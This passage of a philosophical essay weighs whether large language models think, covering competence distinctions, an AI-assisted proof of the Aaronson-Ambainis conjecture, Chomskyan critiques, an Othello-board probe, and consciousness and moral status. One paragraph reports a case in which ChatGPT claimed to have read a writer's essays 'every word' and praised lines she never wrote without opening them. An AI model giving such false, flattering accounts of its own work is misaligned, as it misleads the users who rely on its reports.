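In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) make the argument closest to the one from word retrieval, and theirs is the version we can test against recent events. They distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding language and using it in the world. They base the distinction on neuroscientific evidence that people use different brain systems for language and for reasoning. *Large Language Models* (2023) reports that they paraphrase the two as being good at language and being good at thought. They found that models had become surprisingly good at formal competence, but that their performance on functional competence was "spotty" and often depended on special training or on connecting the model to other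 programs.

The philosopher Buckner drew a similar conclusion about models that have only learned to predict text. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a draft chapter, he treats them as models of the human language faculty alone. He says they lack memories that last from one chat to the next, steady goals, and anything like an imagination for trying out new situations. He proposes using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system whose other parts would supply these abilities. He adds that his description fits GPT-3 but perhaps not later systems.

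A child or a model can fail a test despite having the ability it measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she didn't understand the wording of the question. A model without conversational training may fail the same test because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer the highest probability. A model may also pass without having the ability if it has seen the answer before.

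Open problems in mathematics avoid this second difficulty, since nobody has written down a solution for a model to repeat. If models could find words but not reason, they should be nearly useless on such problems. In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, in The Quantum Insider, explains that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote on his blog that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

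So the prediction that large language models would reason poorly has failed, at least in mathematics. Neither looking up a stored answer nor writing fluently can explain a new proof, because a new proof isn't stored anywhere and almost all possible pages of fluent mathematics are wrong.

Mahowald and colleagues can keep their distinction, because they allowed for special training and outside programs, and today's systems have both. It may be partly true that predicting ordinary text gave these systems language and that their reasoning came from what developers added, such as reinforcement learning. But that makes the distinction one between kinds of training, and it is no reason to say that the finished system doesn't reason.

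A critic can also point out that the model's reasoning is in words and symbols, whereas S.O. calculated after losing nearly all his words. But the proof is still a result of reasoning, since human mathematicians can rarely do without written symbols either.

The objection that mathematics doesn't require a system to understand anything is harder to answer. Lean checks every step of a proof by its form alone, and nobody supposes that Lean is thinking about quantum computers. Perhaps a language model also follows forms, only with much better guesses about which step to try. Finding a proof takes far more than checking one, because there are so many possible next steps that a system needs some sense of which are promising. But we can't tell from the proof whether that sense involves grasping what the symbols are about. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence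 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They were worried about the purpose of mathematics, not about whether models think, but a critic can use the same distinction between solving and understanding.

### If language is thought

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky object to models on nearly opposite grounds. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) describe language as a system inside the mind that builds "hierarchical thought structures", which people may or may not say aloud, rather than as a means of expressing thoughts that come from elsewhere. They say models analyse strings of words that have already lost this structure. They don't say outright that models can't think, but they do say that models form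 no structures that determine meaning. If thoughts consist of such structures, this amounts to much the same claim.

Mahowald and colleagues therefore credit models with language but doubt that they think, while Bolhuis and colleagues deny that models have language in the sense that matters for thought. The two criticisms don't add up to a stronger case, because each depends on a premise that the other rejects. If language and thought are separate, as Mahowald and colleagues hold, a model's lack of human grammar doesn't show that it can't think. If language produces thought, as Bolhuis and colleagues hold, a model with a full command of language would also think. The cases of men with aphasia who could still calculate support the view that language and thought are separate.

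Bolhuis and colleagues mainly cite evidence from impossible languages, whose rules depend on a word's position in the sentence, not on how words group into phrases. Such a language might negate every sentence by putting "not" after the third word. No human language works like that, and they hold that children can't acquire such rules, whereas models learn them readily. The evidence about models is mixed. A 2024 study by Julie Kallini and colleagues found that models learned English better than impossible versions of it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that models did worst on text with the words in random order, which isn't a language. Two other studies found that models cope with reversed text about as well as with normal text.

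Even if models learn every impossible language with ease, this shows that they can learn more kinds of pattern than a child can, not that they fail to learn hierarchical ones. The commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reasonably objects to judging models by how well they fit one particular theory of language.

### The case for beliefs and desires

The arguments against thought in models have so far been inconclusive, but that is no reason to believe that models think. Goldstein and Levinstein make the case for thought in two parts, asking first whether models have internal states that represent the world, and then whether models act in ways that reveal beliefs and desires.

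For the first part, they go through the main philosophical theories of representation. These variously require a state to carry information about what it represents, affect what the system does, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have gained this role through some process of selection. Their best example is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Using a probe on the model's activations, the researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Researchers can edit those activations to test whether the model uses them to choose its moves. The model also played equally well in games with an opening that had been left out of its training. This is hard to describe without saying that the model keeps track of the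 board.

Representing a board does not amount to believing or wanting anything, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models do either inconclusive. Some behaviour looks purposeful. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 offered more if it had previously been the player receiving offers. But a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, and a system whose apparent goals change with the phrasing hardly seems to want anything. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that the model may always have the same goal of pleasing the user. Both ideas need testing, for instance by measuring whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the instructions change.

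The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", because people successfully make sense of what it does by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But such explanations sometimes fail. Stone and Stojnić describe a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading them, "every word", and praised lines that she had never written, but it hadn't opened the essays. Anyone who explained its replies by supposing that it had read her work and liked it would have been wrong about both.

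*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that use a language model to act and that store some of their information in ordinary sentences. On a wide range of theories, such programs can have beliefs and desires. Most of these theories define a belief by what it does, such as guiding action together with a desire, whatever the system is like inside. The exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by the scientific account of how human minds work. On that theory, a system whose insides differ enough from ours may have no beliefs, however it behaves.

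The argument from word retrieval needs a theory of this kind. If a thought is a state that plays the role thoughts play in human psychology, and part of that role is to come before the search for words, then a missing stage does count against thought in models. But the more closely the theory ties thought to the details of human speech, the harder it becomes to say that the lioness, or anything else that doesn't speak, has thoughts. If the theory includes only what people and lions have in common, it no longer requires a stage before word retrieval.

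### Thinking, consciousness and moral status

Some people who say that models don't think mean that models have no conscious experience. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be wholly unconscious, and they cite experiments in which people worked for rewards they had seen too briefly to notice. If they are right, proof that a model reasons wouldn't show that it is conscious. Finding that a model doesn't reason also wouldn't, by itself, show that it feels nothing.

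The stages of speech don't help much in judging whether a model is conscious either. A speaker is unaware of selecting a lemma, and she may also be unaware of preparing a message, since writers often produce sensible text without stopping to think. So a model could have a stage like conceptual preparation and be no more conscious of it than we are. Consciousness also doesn't depend on having that stage, because a newborn baby can feel pain without having a message to put into words.

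Theories of consciousness use criteria other than the stages of speech. Under the workspace theory that Dehaene and Naccache applied to Claude, the criterion is whether a system makes information available to many processes at once, regardless of whether that information came before or after a word. Some evidence, such as the J-space experiments, is relevant to both the stage claim and consciousness, but its implications for each are separate. If the J-space turned out to hold only unspoken words, that would support the stage claim, but the J-space could still be a workspace.

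Moral status raises the further question of whether a model can be harmed. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that to harm someone is to frustrate her desires. If frustrating desires is enough for harm, a model with stable desires could matter morally even if it felt nothing. They add that consciousness may also be necessary. Neither view depends on how the model gets from an idea to a word. People with severe aphasia who can't produce a single name have the same moral status as everyone else, and a weather program that chooses the content of a forecast before the wording has no moral status.
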